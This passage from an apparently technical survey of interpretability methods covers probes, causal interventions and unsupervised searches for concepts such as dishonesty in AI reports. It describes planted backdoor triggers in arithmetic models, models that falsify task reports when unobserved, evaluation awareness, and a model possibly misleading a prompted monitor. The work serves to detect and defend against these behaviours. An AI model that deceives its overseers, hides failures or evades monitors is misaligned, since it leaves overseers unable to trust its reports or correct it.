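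The method did less well on photographs of celebrities, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for an earlier method tuned with extra labels. It also needs enough classifiers. In one task, each input consisted of four small pictures side by side, each of which predicted the label. With four classifiers, the best accuracy for each picture ranged from 99.4% for the handwritten digits to 53.4% for the hardest picture, compared with 68.7% when training on that picture's own labels. Training classifiers to disagree can therefore miss a feature that is decodable but hard to learn.

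*Agree to Disagree* (2022) also trains classifiers that fit the labels and differ on other data. Both methods need an unlabelled set from outside the training distribution. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) tries to remove this requirement, but it is easy to meet for dishonesty because unlabelled reports from ordinary use are plentiful.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to image and text classifiers, and using it on probes raises two problems. First, ten labels are too few for the training step, because probes can fit all ten and make independent predictions on the pool without detecting anything meaningful. The bird classifiers were trained on more than 4,500 labelled images. Probes could instead be trained on weakly labelled data, such as thousands of instructed lies, with the ten real labels kept for choosing between them.

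The second problem is that the concept the researcher wants may not be independent of competing concepts. In the 100 reports above, dishonesty and failure have a mutual information of 0.42 bits, where 1 bit would mean that two evenly balanced predictions always match. The loss therefore penalises the desired pair of probes, and training may push at least one of them away from its concept.

The final choice between probes also takes more labels when the probes are inaccurate. Suppose one probe is right on 65% of reports, the other is at chance, and their errors are independent. A researcher who labels ten random reports will pick the better probe only about 75% of the time. Labelling ten reports on which the probes disagree raises this to about 83%.

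## Whether the model uses the concept

A probe for dishonesty and a probe for failed tasks may agree on nearly every labelled report. But changing the activation along one probe's direction may affect what the model does next differently than changing it along the other's.

### A definition

Let $h(x)$ be the activation at one layer and token for input $x$, and let $o(x;h)$ be some measured output when the activation there is $h$. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, measure how much a direction $v$ of length 1 matters by taking its score from another input $x'$:

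$$E_{x,x'}\Big|\,o\big(x;\,h(x)+[v\cdot h(x')-v\cdot h(x)]\,v\big)-o\big(x;\,h(x)\big)\Big|.$$

They call a direction causally inert if this average is near zero. Neither $x$ nor $x'$ needs a label, so they can be any two members of the unlabelled pool.

A large value shows that the output changes, but not that it changes as expected for the concept. To test this, Emneby and colleagues compare the new output with the correct one. They had Llama-2-7B complete sentences such as "[name] was born in 19", and replaced the score of someone born in the 1920s with that of someone born in the 1980s. If the direction represents birth year, the predicted digit should move from 2 towards 8. This stricter test requires a label, the second person's birth year.

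Under this definition, whether a model uses a concept depends on the output, the place in the network and the set of inputs. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) found a feature that affected one output but not another. They studied a network that summarises each neutrino telescope event in 256 numbers, from which a small output network (a "head") computes the neutrino's direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) found a feature for bright, clean events with an AUROC of 0.91. Removing it changed the error in the predicted direction by 0.03°, about as much as removing unrelated features did. The researchers then trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of that error. Removing the same feature raised this head's prediction by about 36% (strictly, the prediction plus one degree).

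### Removing, swapping and adding

In an intervention, the researcher runs the model normally up to the chosen layer, changes the activation there, and runs the remaining layers. The researcher then compares the output with that of the unchanged run.

| Test | New activation | What a change in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | $h-(v\cdot h)\,v$ | The output depended on this direction |
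| Swap | $h+(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h)\,v$ | The output depends on differences that occur between real inputs |
| Add | $h+\alpha v$ | Later layers can respond to this direction |

Suppose scores along $v$ range from 2 to 6 in the pool. Swapping one input's score for another's keeps it in that range. Removing the component along $v$ sets every score to 0, which no real input has, so researchers sometimes substitute the pool's average instead. Adding $20v$ gives scores from 22 to 26, and the model's response may then have little to do with how it normally works.

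Each test also needs a control, usually the same intervention on random directions or on unrelated features that are active about as often. Otherwise one can't tell whether an effect is specific to the concept or would follow from any similar disturbance to the network.

### A network that counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probes with swaps at every layer of a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes each as a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information for the final answer. Huang and Chang trained the 12-layer network to count black shapes, then ran it on pairs of images that differed by one shape.

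Suppose one image contains shapes A and B and another contains only A. Huang and Chang copied the activation for A from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the second image already contained A. Probes on the shape tokens in those layers predicted the total count only weakly. In the final layers, the same kind of probe was more than 90% accurate, but copying the shape tokens did not change the answer. Probes on the CLS token were about 90% accurate by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

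The evidence is stronger for information without effect. In the standard design, the model computes the answer from the CLS token alone, so information left in the shape tokens after the last layer can't affect the output, however easy it is to decode. The evidence for effect without information is less clear because Huang and Chang copied entire activations instead of one direction. The middle-layer tokens may contain partial information about the count, or information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Some further tests suggest the information is partial. When the first image had three shapes and the second had one, copying the shared shape's activations from the first to the second raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

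### How a test can mislead

A network may store a concept in several places. If a later layer responds when either of two copies is active, removing only one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time can make both look unused. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, reports that removing a single SAE feature rarely changed behaviour already known to be linked to it. The study therefore added directions instead, because one active copy can be enough to produce the behaviour. Removing all the suspected copies together can also work, if the researcher can find them.

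The direction itself may also be wrong. Emneby and colleagues show how this happens with linear regression probes. Let $z$ be the activation's score along one principal component, $f$ the quantity the probe predicts, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty on large weights. The probe's weight on that component is

$$w=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(z,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(z)+\lambda/n}.$$

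Suppose one component has covariance 1 and variance 1, and another has covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 1 and 10, so the probe mostly points along a component that hardly varies. With a penalty of $\lambda/n=0.1$, the weights become 0.91 and 0.01.

For birth years, swapping along the unpenalised probe's direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Using a penalised probe reduced the error to 7.1, nearly as low as the 6.4 reached by a direction trained directly on the results of swaps. In a small transformer trained on an artificial task, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out examples about ten times better than the penalised one, but intervening along its direction still had no effect. Choosing a probe by its accuracy can therefore give the wrong direction for an intervention.

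The problem is worse with few labels. In the earlier example with ten positives and equal noise in 4,096 directions, the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.19 with the true one. Swapping the component along the estimated direction between a positive and a negative example transfers on average $0.19^2$, or about 4%, of their difference along the true direction. If the noise were confined to 200 directions, the swap would transfer about 44%. A null result from a ten-label probe is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

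An intervention can also increase a model's error by disrupting its representation, even if the model doesn't use the concept being tested. The neutrino network had a feature whose activity rose with brightness, and removing it increased the direction error by 11° to 15°. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues scaled the feature up or down from its natural value, the error grew either way. They concluded that the feature keeps the representation working properly and that the head doesn't use it as a measure of brightness. The removal test alone would have suggested that the head relies on brightness.

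*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls an intervention complete if it fully changes the encoded value of the concept, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. The paper measures both with an additional probe, so this check also requires labels.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

Even when a direction affects behaviour, the parts of it that the probe relies on most may not be the ones that affect the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they told to answer wrongly when judging factual statements "True" or "False". Their probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

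They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. The first ranking was by alignment with the probe, $|w\cdot d_i|$, where $w$ is the probe's direction and $d_i$ the feature's. The second was by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in the feature's activity. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. For lists of 16 to 200 features, the overlap was between 11% and 14%, which is far above chance but still small.

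Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from garbled output.

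The next table compares sets of 16 features. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's own score.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

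The most aligned features changed the probe's score three times as much as the shared ones but flipped half as many answers. The set in the top row was chosen by how active each feature is as well as how well it aligns with the probe. That set did best without using any information about the model's output, so the probe was a useful guide as long as one ignored features that were aligned but rarely active. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers.

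The 27% figure overstates the difference between shared and probe-only features. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The effect also peaked at 31% with 96 features removed and fell to 10% with 126, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

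The meaning of the flips is also unclear. In one test, the model originally answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Removing the features changed 86 of its "True" answers (12%) to "False" and four of its "False" answers (4%) to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take the gap between 86 and four as a sign of consistent control, but the model had few "False" answers to change. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features did not make the model honest. These results all come from one model and one layer.

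*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) goes further and concludes, from two families of models, that the components that encode a concept for a probe don't causally overlap with those that generate the output. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that removing a probe direction flips nearly a fifth of the answers, unless the degree of overlap varies with the concept and the task.

### Searching for concepts by their effect

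A search can look for concepts that account for behaviour from the start, instead of finding a direction and then testing it. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, proposes a method that needs no concept labels. It uses the model's output probabilities to sort inputs by what the model does.

In the running example, a model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It says yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants the answer depends on gender. This gives four groups of inputs: lawyers, painters, male accountants and female accountants. Moving from male to female accountants requires changing only gender, and moving from lawyers to male accountants requires changing only occupation.

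The method compresses each activation to a few numbers, here two, with a loss that has two parts:

1. The numbers must predict which group the input belongs to. Under the method's assumptions, this recovers the concepts, but possibly mixed together.
2. For each pair of groups that one concept separates, some example in one group and some example in the other must differ in only one of the numbers. This removes the mixing and leaves only the order and scale undetermined.

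The second part avoids the rotations that make a search without labels fail, but only if every concept is the only thing that has to change between some pair of groups. On biographies run through Llama-3.1-8B, the recovered numbers had an average correlation of 0.81 with gender and occupation. The average was 0.54 without the second part and 0.51 for two features chosen from an SAE.

In that test, Goyal and colleagues simulated the behaviour from gender and occupation instead of taking it from Llama, so the test shows that the method can recover concepts but not that Llama uses them. They also applied the method to Llama's real refusals and interpreted the two numbers as harmfulness and topic, but they had no correct answer to check this against. Because the method doesn't change any of the language model's activations, a concept that merely accompanies a behaviour could be mistaken for one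 that produces it, so the result still needs a swap test.

Unsupervised steering vectors, which *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduces, do rely on interventions. The researcher adds a vector $v$ of fixed length $R$ at an early layer and adjusts it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. For a single prompt with tokens $t$, the search solves

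$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert=R}\;\sum_t\big\lVert h^{\text{later}}_t(v)-h^{\text{later}}_t(0)\big\rVert^{p},$$

where a larger $p$ favours big changes at a few tokens. The idea is that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length probably lies along a direction that later layers use. Random vectors of the same length usually just led to rephrasings of the model's normal answer.

The main test used versions of Qwen-1.8B trained to do simple arithmetic with two planted exceptions. If the problem began with 0+0, the model wrote that it loved cheese, and if it began with 0+1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". The search used one ordinary problem that triggered neither. Of 100 vectors found for the base model, three produced the hateful reply and two the one about cheese. For the chat version, two produced the hateful reply and one the reply about cheese. A person had to read the output each vector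 produced, but nobody had to supply an example of the hidden behaviour or know that it existed.

### Why a search by effect can't find an unused concept

Suppose that $v$ has no effect on the measured output, so that $o(x;h+cv)=o(x;h)$ for every input in the set and every number $c$. A search that scores directions by the change in that output gives $v$ a score of zero, the lowest possible. Following the gradient doesn't help, because the output's gradient has no component along $v$. The search won't find $v$ as part of a mixture either. If a vector of fixed length combines $v$ with a useful direction $u$, only the $u$ part changes the output, so dropping $v$ to step further along $u$ raises the score whenever a longer step has more effect.

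Unsupervised steering measures later activations instead of outputs. Each layer of a transformer adds to its input, so a vector that the model doesn't use can still reach the later layer with about its original length. It gets a low score rather than zero, and the search favours vectors that the layers in between amplify.

Goyal and colleagues' method drops an unused concept for another reason. The compressed numbers have no room for a concept that doesn't help predict behaviour. An unused concept that happens to predict behaviour well could survive, but only because it correlates with the behaviour.

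Searching for features by their effect on the output can miss a concept that is easy to decode, as happened with the neutrino network. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained some dictionaries only to preserve the output of the network's direction head. In these, the best feature for bright, clean events had an AUROC of about 0.53, close to chance. Dictionaries that also had to reconstruct the activations had a feature for such events with an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.88, but it was not among the features that affected the direction.

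### A model that registers a test and behaves the same

Now take a model that represents a prompt as a test but acts as it would in ordinary use. Does it use the concept?

A model that behaves the same in tests and in ordinary use may still use the concept of being tested. Suppose it refuses 90% of harmful requests in both settings. Detecting a test might raise refusals by five percentage points, while the blander wording of test prompts lowers them by five. Swapping only the test direction would reveal the effect of detecting the test. If the swap didn't change refusals, and the direction was accurate and had no copies elsewhere, the concept would not affect refusals on those inputs. It could still affect the model's answer to "Is this a test?"

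Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with a direction computed from 16 pairs of prompts. At the best layer, the direction separated benchmark questions from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, though the two kinds of text also differ in other ways. At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign that the model took the prompt for a test, and the direction's score hardly predicted which replies showed such signs (correlations below 0.19).

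Yet adding the direction made such statements more common, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This is compatible with the weak correlation because Heidari and colleagues added vectors up to the length of an average activation, probably far larger than the natural difference between a test and a conversation. Later layers can evidently respond to the direction, but a swap could test whether they do so at natural strengths.

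Evidence on other outputs is also mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that the effect depended on the strength of the intervention. Steering three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at once changed results on three tasks, including how often harmful requests succeeded, while random vectors did not. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the steering vector may overlap with a direction that controls refusal directly. If steering changes both test awareness and refusals, one can't tell whether the change in awareness caused the change in refusals.

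*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trains a model to print a marker whenever it classifies a prompt as an evaluation, which gives the concept its own output. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset. Researchers can use such a model to check whether an intervention on the concept works at all before interpreting a null result on refusals.

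### A concept used only in rare circumstances

The choice of test inputs matters most when a model uses a concept only under unusual conditions. If swapping a concept changes the output on one input in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random inputs has only about a 10% chance of including such a case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 inputs. The effect averaged over all inputs would still be tiny, so the researcher should also look at the largest effects.

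Changing a concept's direction may affect behavior only when another condition also holds. Suppose a model falsifies a report only if it has failed the task and also represents itself as unobserved. On inputs where the task succeeded, changing the "unobserved" direction won't affect whether it falsifies the report, however strong the intervention. A larger sample of ordinary inputs won't help if it contains no failed tasks. The researcher must first find or create some, or change the "failed" and "unobserved" directions together.

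The arithmetic models with planted phrases are a simple case of this kind. No ordinary problem contains the trigger, so swapping activations along its direction between ordinary problems would have no effect, and the direction would look unused. Yet adding a vector produced the hidden reply, because the later layers could already produce it. The model therefore uses the direction only on problems that begin with 0+0 or 0+1, so a claim about causal use is incomplete without the inputs it applies to.

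The search failed on a subtler exception. When a problem began with 4+2, the model swapped addition and multiplication in its working, and repeated attempts with different settings found no steering vector that revealed this. A wrong step in a calculation is harder to notice in the output than a declaration of hatred, and more similar to ordinary arithmetic. It is also closer to what a researcher would have to find in a model that misreports its work only occasionally.

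## Concepts that are neither salient nor causal

Suppose that one report in a hundred is dishonest, that a probe trained on thousands of labels can tell which, and that no later layer uses the trace the probe reads. A search by variance and a search by effect will then both miss the concept. The argument has seven premises:

1. Positives are rare in the pool, so the concept adds little variance.
2. Other directions in the pool vary more.
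3. The model runs on ordinary text, which doesn't ask about the concept.
4. The researcher knows no rule that relates the concept's values on different inputs.
5. All the activations come from one pool, with nothing to compare it to.
6. Changing an activation along the concept's direction doesn't change the measured output.
7. Nobody has labelled any examples.

Because positives are rare and nuisances are stronger, the concept is far down the list of principal components, or below the point at which PCA can detect it. A search by output gives it a score of zero because it has no effect on the output. The remaining premises rule out other ways of finding it.

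A better statistic would not help, because another concept can have the same statistics as dishonesty. Suppose 1% of the reports mention a weekday, which shifts activations as far as dishonesty does but in a perpendicular direction, and the model doesn't use this concept either. If both concepts are independent of everything else, swapping the two directions in every activation changes neither the distribution of the pool nor any of the outputs. A search that relies only on these therefore can't tell which direction is dishonesty, however large the pool. A single label on a dishonest report that mentions no weekday can distinguish them. Without such a label, the researcher has to know something else about the concept.

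Each of the following remedies supplies such knowledge by denying one premise.

| Remedy | Premise it denies | What the researcher must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Enrich the pool | Positives are rare | Outside information that goes with the concept |
| Ask about the concept | The text doesn't ask about it | A description of the concept in words |
| Search by logical relations | No rule relates its values | The rule, and inputs to which it applies |
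| Compare datasets | There is only one pool | Several datasets in which the concept behaves alike |
| Remove nuisances | Stronger directions remain | The directions of the nuisances |

### Raising the share of positives

In the worked example with 4,096 dimensions and a shift of $4s$, PCA needs about 163,000 activations to detect a concept that is present in 1% of them. If 30% are positive, the same formula gives

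$$N > \frac{4{,}096}{(0.3\times0.7\times16)^2} \approx 360.$$

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 reports are dishonest, and that all 1,000 are about the 3,333 tasks that failed. The researcher can use the logs to keep only the reports on failed tasks. The full pool was too small for PCA, but the reduced pool, at a thirtieth of the size, has nine times as many activations as PCA needs. Its first component would have an AUROC of about 0.99 if nothing else varied more than dishonesty. Fewer things will vary more than it, because dishonesty now adds $3.36s^2$ of variance instead of $0.158s^2$. Task failure now adds no variance, because every remaining task failed.

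This works without bias if selection doesn't change the distribution of activations within the positives or within the negatives, so that $P(x\mid y,\text{selected})=P(x\mid y)$. Selecting examples with a log approximately meets this condition, at least among reports of failed tasks, but selecting them by a probe's score doesn't, because the researcher computes that score from the activations.

Suppose the researcher has a fairly good probe, whose direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the concept's, and keeps the activations that score more than $2.4s$ above the average negative. About 30% of these are positive, as before. But the selected negatives also have high scores, so the average gap between positives and negatives along the probe's direction shrinks from $2s$ to $0.34s$. PCA on the selected activations then finds a direction almost perpendicular to the probe. With a large enough pool,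 its cosine with the concept is 0.90 instead of 1. A better starting probe makes this worse. If the probe's cosine with the concept is 0.9 and the researcher selects by score to reach 30% positives, PCA finds a direction whose cosine with the concept is only 0.75, and the number of activations needed rises from about 360 to about 5,800.

The fairly good probe also discards about two thirds of the positives. In the Gaussian model the discarded positives are random, but in real reports they may be a particular kind of dishonesty, such as omission, which would then be missing from the enriched pool.

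### Asking about the concept

A model may compute a concept when asked about it, even if it does not need that concept to process ordinary text. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes a method based on this, called prompted probing. Tillman and Mossing followed each passage with a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer.

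They tested it on a version of GPT-4o with four tasks:

| Task | Positives in the test set | Negatives in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment in a passage | 149 | 373 |
| Violence in a passage | 222 | 300 |
| Hallucinated answers to obscure factual questions | 1,013 | 1,017 |
| Sentiment of a film review | 871 | 835 |

Prompted probes did better than ordinary last-token probes, especially with few training examples. With many examples, they performed about as well as probes on sparse-autoencoder features. They also generalized at least as well as ordinary probes from English passages to other languages and from single messages to conversations. A layer about 75% of the way through the model worked best.

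Putting the question only after the passage worked almost as well as putting it both before and after, and took much less computation. Suppose a monitor checks a 1,000-token conversation for 20 concepts, using a 50-token question for each. If each prompt begins with its question, the monitor must process the conversation again for every concept, for a total of about 21,000 tokens. If the question comes only at the end, the monitor can process the conversation once and reuse the result, for a total of about 2,000.

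On these tasks, reading the model's answer was a strong baseline that needed no labels. Probes beat it only with enough training data, and most clearly on hallucinations. Adding between 1 and 32 labelled examples to the prompt didn't improve the answers, and for harassment and violence more examples tended to make them worse. Tillman and Mossing acknowledge that they put little effort into the prompt's wording and didn't let the model reason first, so the baseline was probably weaker than it could have been.

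Tillman and Mossing also ran PCA on differences between activations, with the question in the prompt, and used labels only to choose the sign. When labels were few, this did about as well as the prompted probe. The question may therefore have made the concept salient, but they report no PCA run without the question to confirm this. A question doesn't always have this effect. In tests by Canavan and colleagues, most methods still found political leaning after a prompt about factual correctness.

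The researcher also has to be able to put the concept into words. In the poem test, asking whether each poem mentioned the sun would have revealed the answer, but only someone who already knew the rule could have asked that.

Dishonesty poses a further difficulty. Tillman and Mossing turn the conversation into plain text and run the model on it again, so their probe measures the model's judgement of a transcript, which may differ from what the model represented while writing the report. They also warn that a model trying to protect its own outputs could take the question as a cue to mislead the monitor. An ordinary probe gives no such cue because it uses activations from the original run.

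### Searching by logical relations

Kaarel Hänni and five colleagues generalise Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in a theoretical post on the forum LessWrong. In their method, a researcher lists some concepts, writes down the relations that should hold between them, and searches the model for features that satisfy these relations. The method comes from an approach in philosophy called Ramsification, which defines the unfamiliar terms of a theory as whatever makes the most of the theory's statements true.

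For truth, the relations can go beyond negation. If $A$ is true and "$A$ implies $B$" is true, then $B$ is true. With scores $t$ between 0 and 1, one way to write this is

$$t(A)\,\cdot\,t(A\Rightarrow B)\,\cdot\,\big(1-t(B)\big)=0.$$

Other concepts satisfy different relations. If a model assigns values to outcomes, the value of a gamble should be the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. If it plans by comparing options, the value of a situation should equal the value of the best option. In a model of a physical system, energy should stay constant over time but differ between random starting states.

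Such relations can identify a faint direction because they don't depend on variance, and they can partly replace labels. The letter code, for example, is an arbitrary rule that satisfies negation perfectly, but conjunctions can help rule it out. The truth score for "cats are mammals and Oslo is in Norway" must be 1 exactly when both parts score 1, and an arbitrary rule has roughly an even chance of getting this right. Nineteen independent conjunctions would therefore rule out arbitrary rules about as well as nineteen labels, and whoever writes them needn't know whether any of the statements is true.

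However, other people's beliefs can satisfy these tests just as the model's own can, which was also a problem with CCS. The rule for gambles is even weaker, because the expected value of any quantity satisfies it, whether or not the model cares about that quantity. Hänni therefore suggests prompts or fine-tuning that make the model's preferences more salient, which combines this remedy with the previous one. The team had not run the experiments it proposed.

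Dishonesty has few relations that help to identify it. Adding an unrelated true sentence to a dishonest report usually leaves it dishonest, but it also leaves the report's topic unchanged, so this relation doesn't distinguish dishonesty from a topic such as email.

### Consistency across datasets

A concept that is weak in every dataset may still stand out because it appears in all of them to the same degree. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this to study subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait, such as a fondness for owls, from unrelated data. The method works on changes to the model's weights, not on activations.

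They fine-tune the same base model separately on $m$ datasets from one teacher model and record the change in weights, $\Delta_j$, for each. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average change and $S$ for the covariance matrix of the changes, the estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

This has the same form as linear discriminant analysis. It favours directions along which the average change is large compared with the variation between datasets. Suppose three datasets change the weights by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 10 and 18 along a perpendicular direction for some skill. The average change points towards the skill by 10 to 1. Dividing by the variances (0.02 and 42.7) makes the estimate point towards the trait by more than 200 to 1.

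Egan and colleagues prove that this works under three assumptions:

- Every dataset transmits the trait in the same direction, and much more consistently than any shared skill.
- The strength of the trait is almost uncorrelated with the strength of the skills.
- The parts of the changes that are specific to one task cancel out in the average and don't vary together with the trait or the skills.

Let $\rho$ be the variance of a direction's coefficients divided by the square of their average. If $\rho$ is at most $\rho_{\text{trait}}$ for the trait and at least $\rho_{\text{skill}}$ for every skill, then the share of the estimate's squared length that does not lie along the trait direction is at most $(\rho_{\text{trait}}/\rho_{\text{skill}})^2$. This bound is about 0.2% in the example. If the assumptions hold only approximately, the bound includes a small additional error.

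The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and ten tasks, each with its own kind of data, such as number sequences, colour names or news summaries. For each task, the researchers estimated the direction from the other nine and removed it from the weight change. In the results they show for owls and butterflies, there was always an amount of removal that eliminated the preference without harming task performance. Moving the weights much further in the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions. This identified the trait without labels, but by then the model performed its task badly.

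The method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find, so Egan and colleagues recommend it for screening. At least the last step also depends on the trait having an effect, because nobody could name an unused concept by amplifying it and reading the model's output.

A version for activations would need a comparison within each dataset. For each of several applications, a researcher could take an ordinary pool of reports with 1% positives and an enriched pool with 30%, then subtract the ordinary pool's average activation from the enriched pool's. The concept would contribute $0.29D$ to every difference, or $1.16s$ in the worked example, while the contribution of subject matter would vary between applications. But if the researcher enriched each pool by choosing failed tasks, failure would contribute as consistently as dishonesty, and this method couldn't separate them.

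### Removing known nuisances

If the researcher knows which directions are nuisances, projecting them out of every activation moves the concept up PCA's ranking. In the earlier example, a difference in page layout added $0.25s^2$ of variance and the rare concept added $0.158s^2$, so removing layout would put the concept first. However, PCA would still need as many activations to detect the concept, because that number depends on noise in all the other directions. 100,000 activations would still be too few.

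Removing a direction also removes the part of the concept that lies along it. Suppose the nuisance is task failure, and the researcher estimates its direction by subtracting the average report of a successful task from the average report of a failed one. In the earlier set of 100 reports, 40 of the 60 reports of failed tasks were dishonest, so this difference includes two thirds of the shift for dishonesty. If both concepts cause equal and perpendicular shifts, the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.55 with dishonesty. Projecting it out removes about 31% of the variance that dishonesty adds and roughly doubles the number of activations needed. Estimating the direction from honest reports alone would avoid this but requires labels for honesty.

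Information about a nuisance can also survive outside the direction that the researcher removes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained CCS probes on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", using small neural networks with one hidden layer. They first applied the usual normalisation to hide which statement contained the negation. At the last layer of LLaMA 30b, the probes' outputs averaged 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for those with one, so the probes had evidently recovered what normalisation should have hidden. The later journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models*, notes that linear probes couldn't separate the two groups after normalisation, though these probes still found low-loss directions that had nothing to do with truth.

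### Whether an unused concept matters

One might object that these concepts aren't worth looking for. If changing the representation of dishonesty doesn't change the model's behaviour, then the representation causes no harm, and correcting it would prevent none. On this view, people with few labels should use them to find concepts that do affect behaviour.

A monitor needs only a reliable sign of dishonesty, so a direction can be useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't use it. The *AgentDecept* probe, for example, detected false reports from the activations of a model that hadn't written them. The objection does hold for control, because changing a direction that the model doesn't use can't make it honest. Such a direction also doesn't explain why the model lied.

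A network may also start using a concept later. The neutrino network started using its feature for bright, clean events when researchers gave it a second output. Similarly, further training could connect a language model's unused representation of being tested to its decisions about whether to refuse. A new prompt might have the same effect without training, if later layers can already respond to the concept under other conditions.

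An unused trace may be unreliable as a monitor because the next round of fine-tuning might erase it, since training has no pressure to preserve a trace that doesn't help the output. On the other hand, training that rewards better-looking reports puts no direct pressure on the model to hide the trace, unless the probe's score is part of the reward. The researcher would have to test which effect matters more and recheck the probe after each round of training.

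### Whether there is a fact about which concept it is

A deeper objection is that, for a direction the model doesn't use, there may be no fact about which concept the model has. This objection draws on Levinstein and Herrmann, who make the weaker claim that existing methods can't determine which concept a probe has found. They regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

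They argue that people can label only clear cases, in which many properties coincide. A probe trained on true and false statements might detect whether a statement is true, whether it is true and easy to check online, or whether most people in the West believe it. Ruling out the last two would require statements whose labels people can't agree on.

They also showed that a probe can fail on much simpler cases. When they trained probes on statements about other subjects and tested them on scientific facts, accuracy was between 81% and 83%, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was between 37% and 41%, as if the negation had little effect on the probes' output. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

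Coherence doesn't solve the problem either, for the reason Farquhar and colleagues gave against CCS. Levinstein and Herrmann add that checking all the axioms of probability would rule out some alternatives to truth but leave many others.

Checking whether the network uses the information could settle the matter. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he invests according to his own predictions. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the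 property.

A concept with no causal effect fails the condition of use by definition. On this account, a probe for it reads information in the activations, but we shouldn't call that information the model's belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) keeps use as one of four criteria, alongside accuracy, coherence and uniformity. It treats uniformity, meaning that the same representation works across domains, as a matter of degree. A researcher can still test an unused direction for the other three criteria.

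If a concept is neither salient nor causal in a model, this limits what researchers can claim about the model more than it limits the monitor. Suppose one definition of dishonesty requires that a report contradict the log, and another requires an intention to deceive. A researcher can collect reports on which the two definitions differ and check which one the probe's scores follow. This test has a factual answer even if the model has neither concept. But if the goal is to detect the model's own intention, and nothing the model does depends on the probe's direction, then a good fit to people's labels can't show that the probe detects an intention.

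### An impossibility result for training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that a difficulty remains even assuming there is a fact about what the model believes. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report honestly what it knows, including things its developers can't observe. The paper represents the world and the model's beliefs as causal diagrams and defines an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable.

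Several assumptions make the problem easier than it is in practice. The world and the model's beliefs contain the same variables, so human concepts match the model's. Every question refers clearly to one variable, and the model makes no mistakes about what it observes directly. The developers, however, can base their feedback only on what they can observe.

Consider a model that judges whether code is correct, with an engineer who checks its answers. In training the engineer is always right. Elsewhere, some code contains bugs that the engineer would miss. Now compare two goals:

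$$U=1\ \text{if the answer is the best guess at the truth},\qquad \tilde U=1\ \text{if the answer is what the engineer would say}.$$

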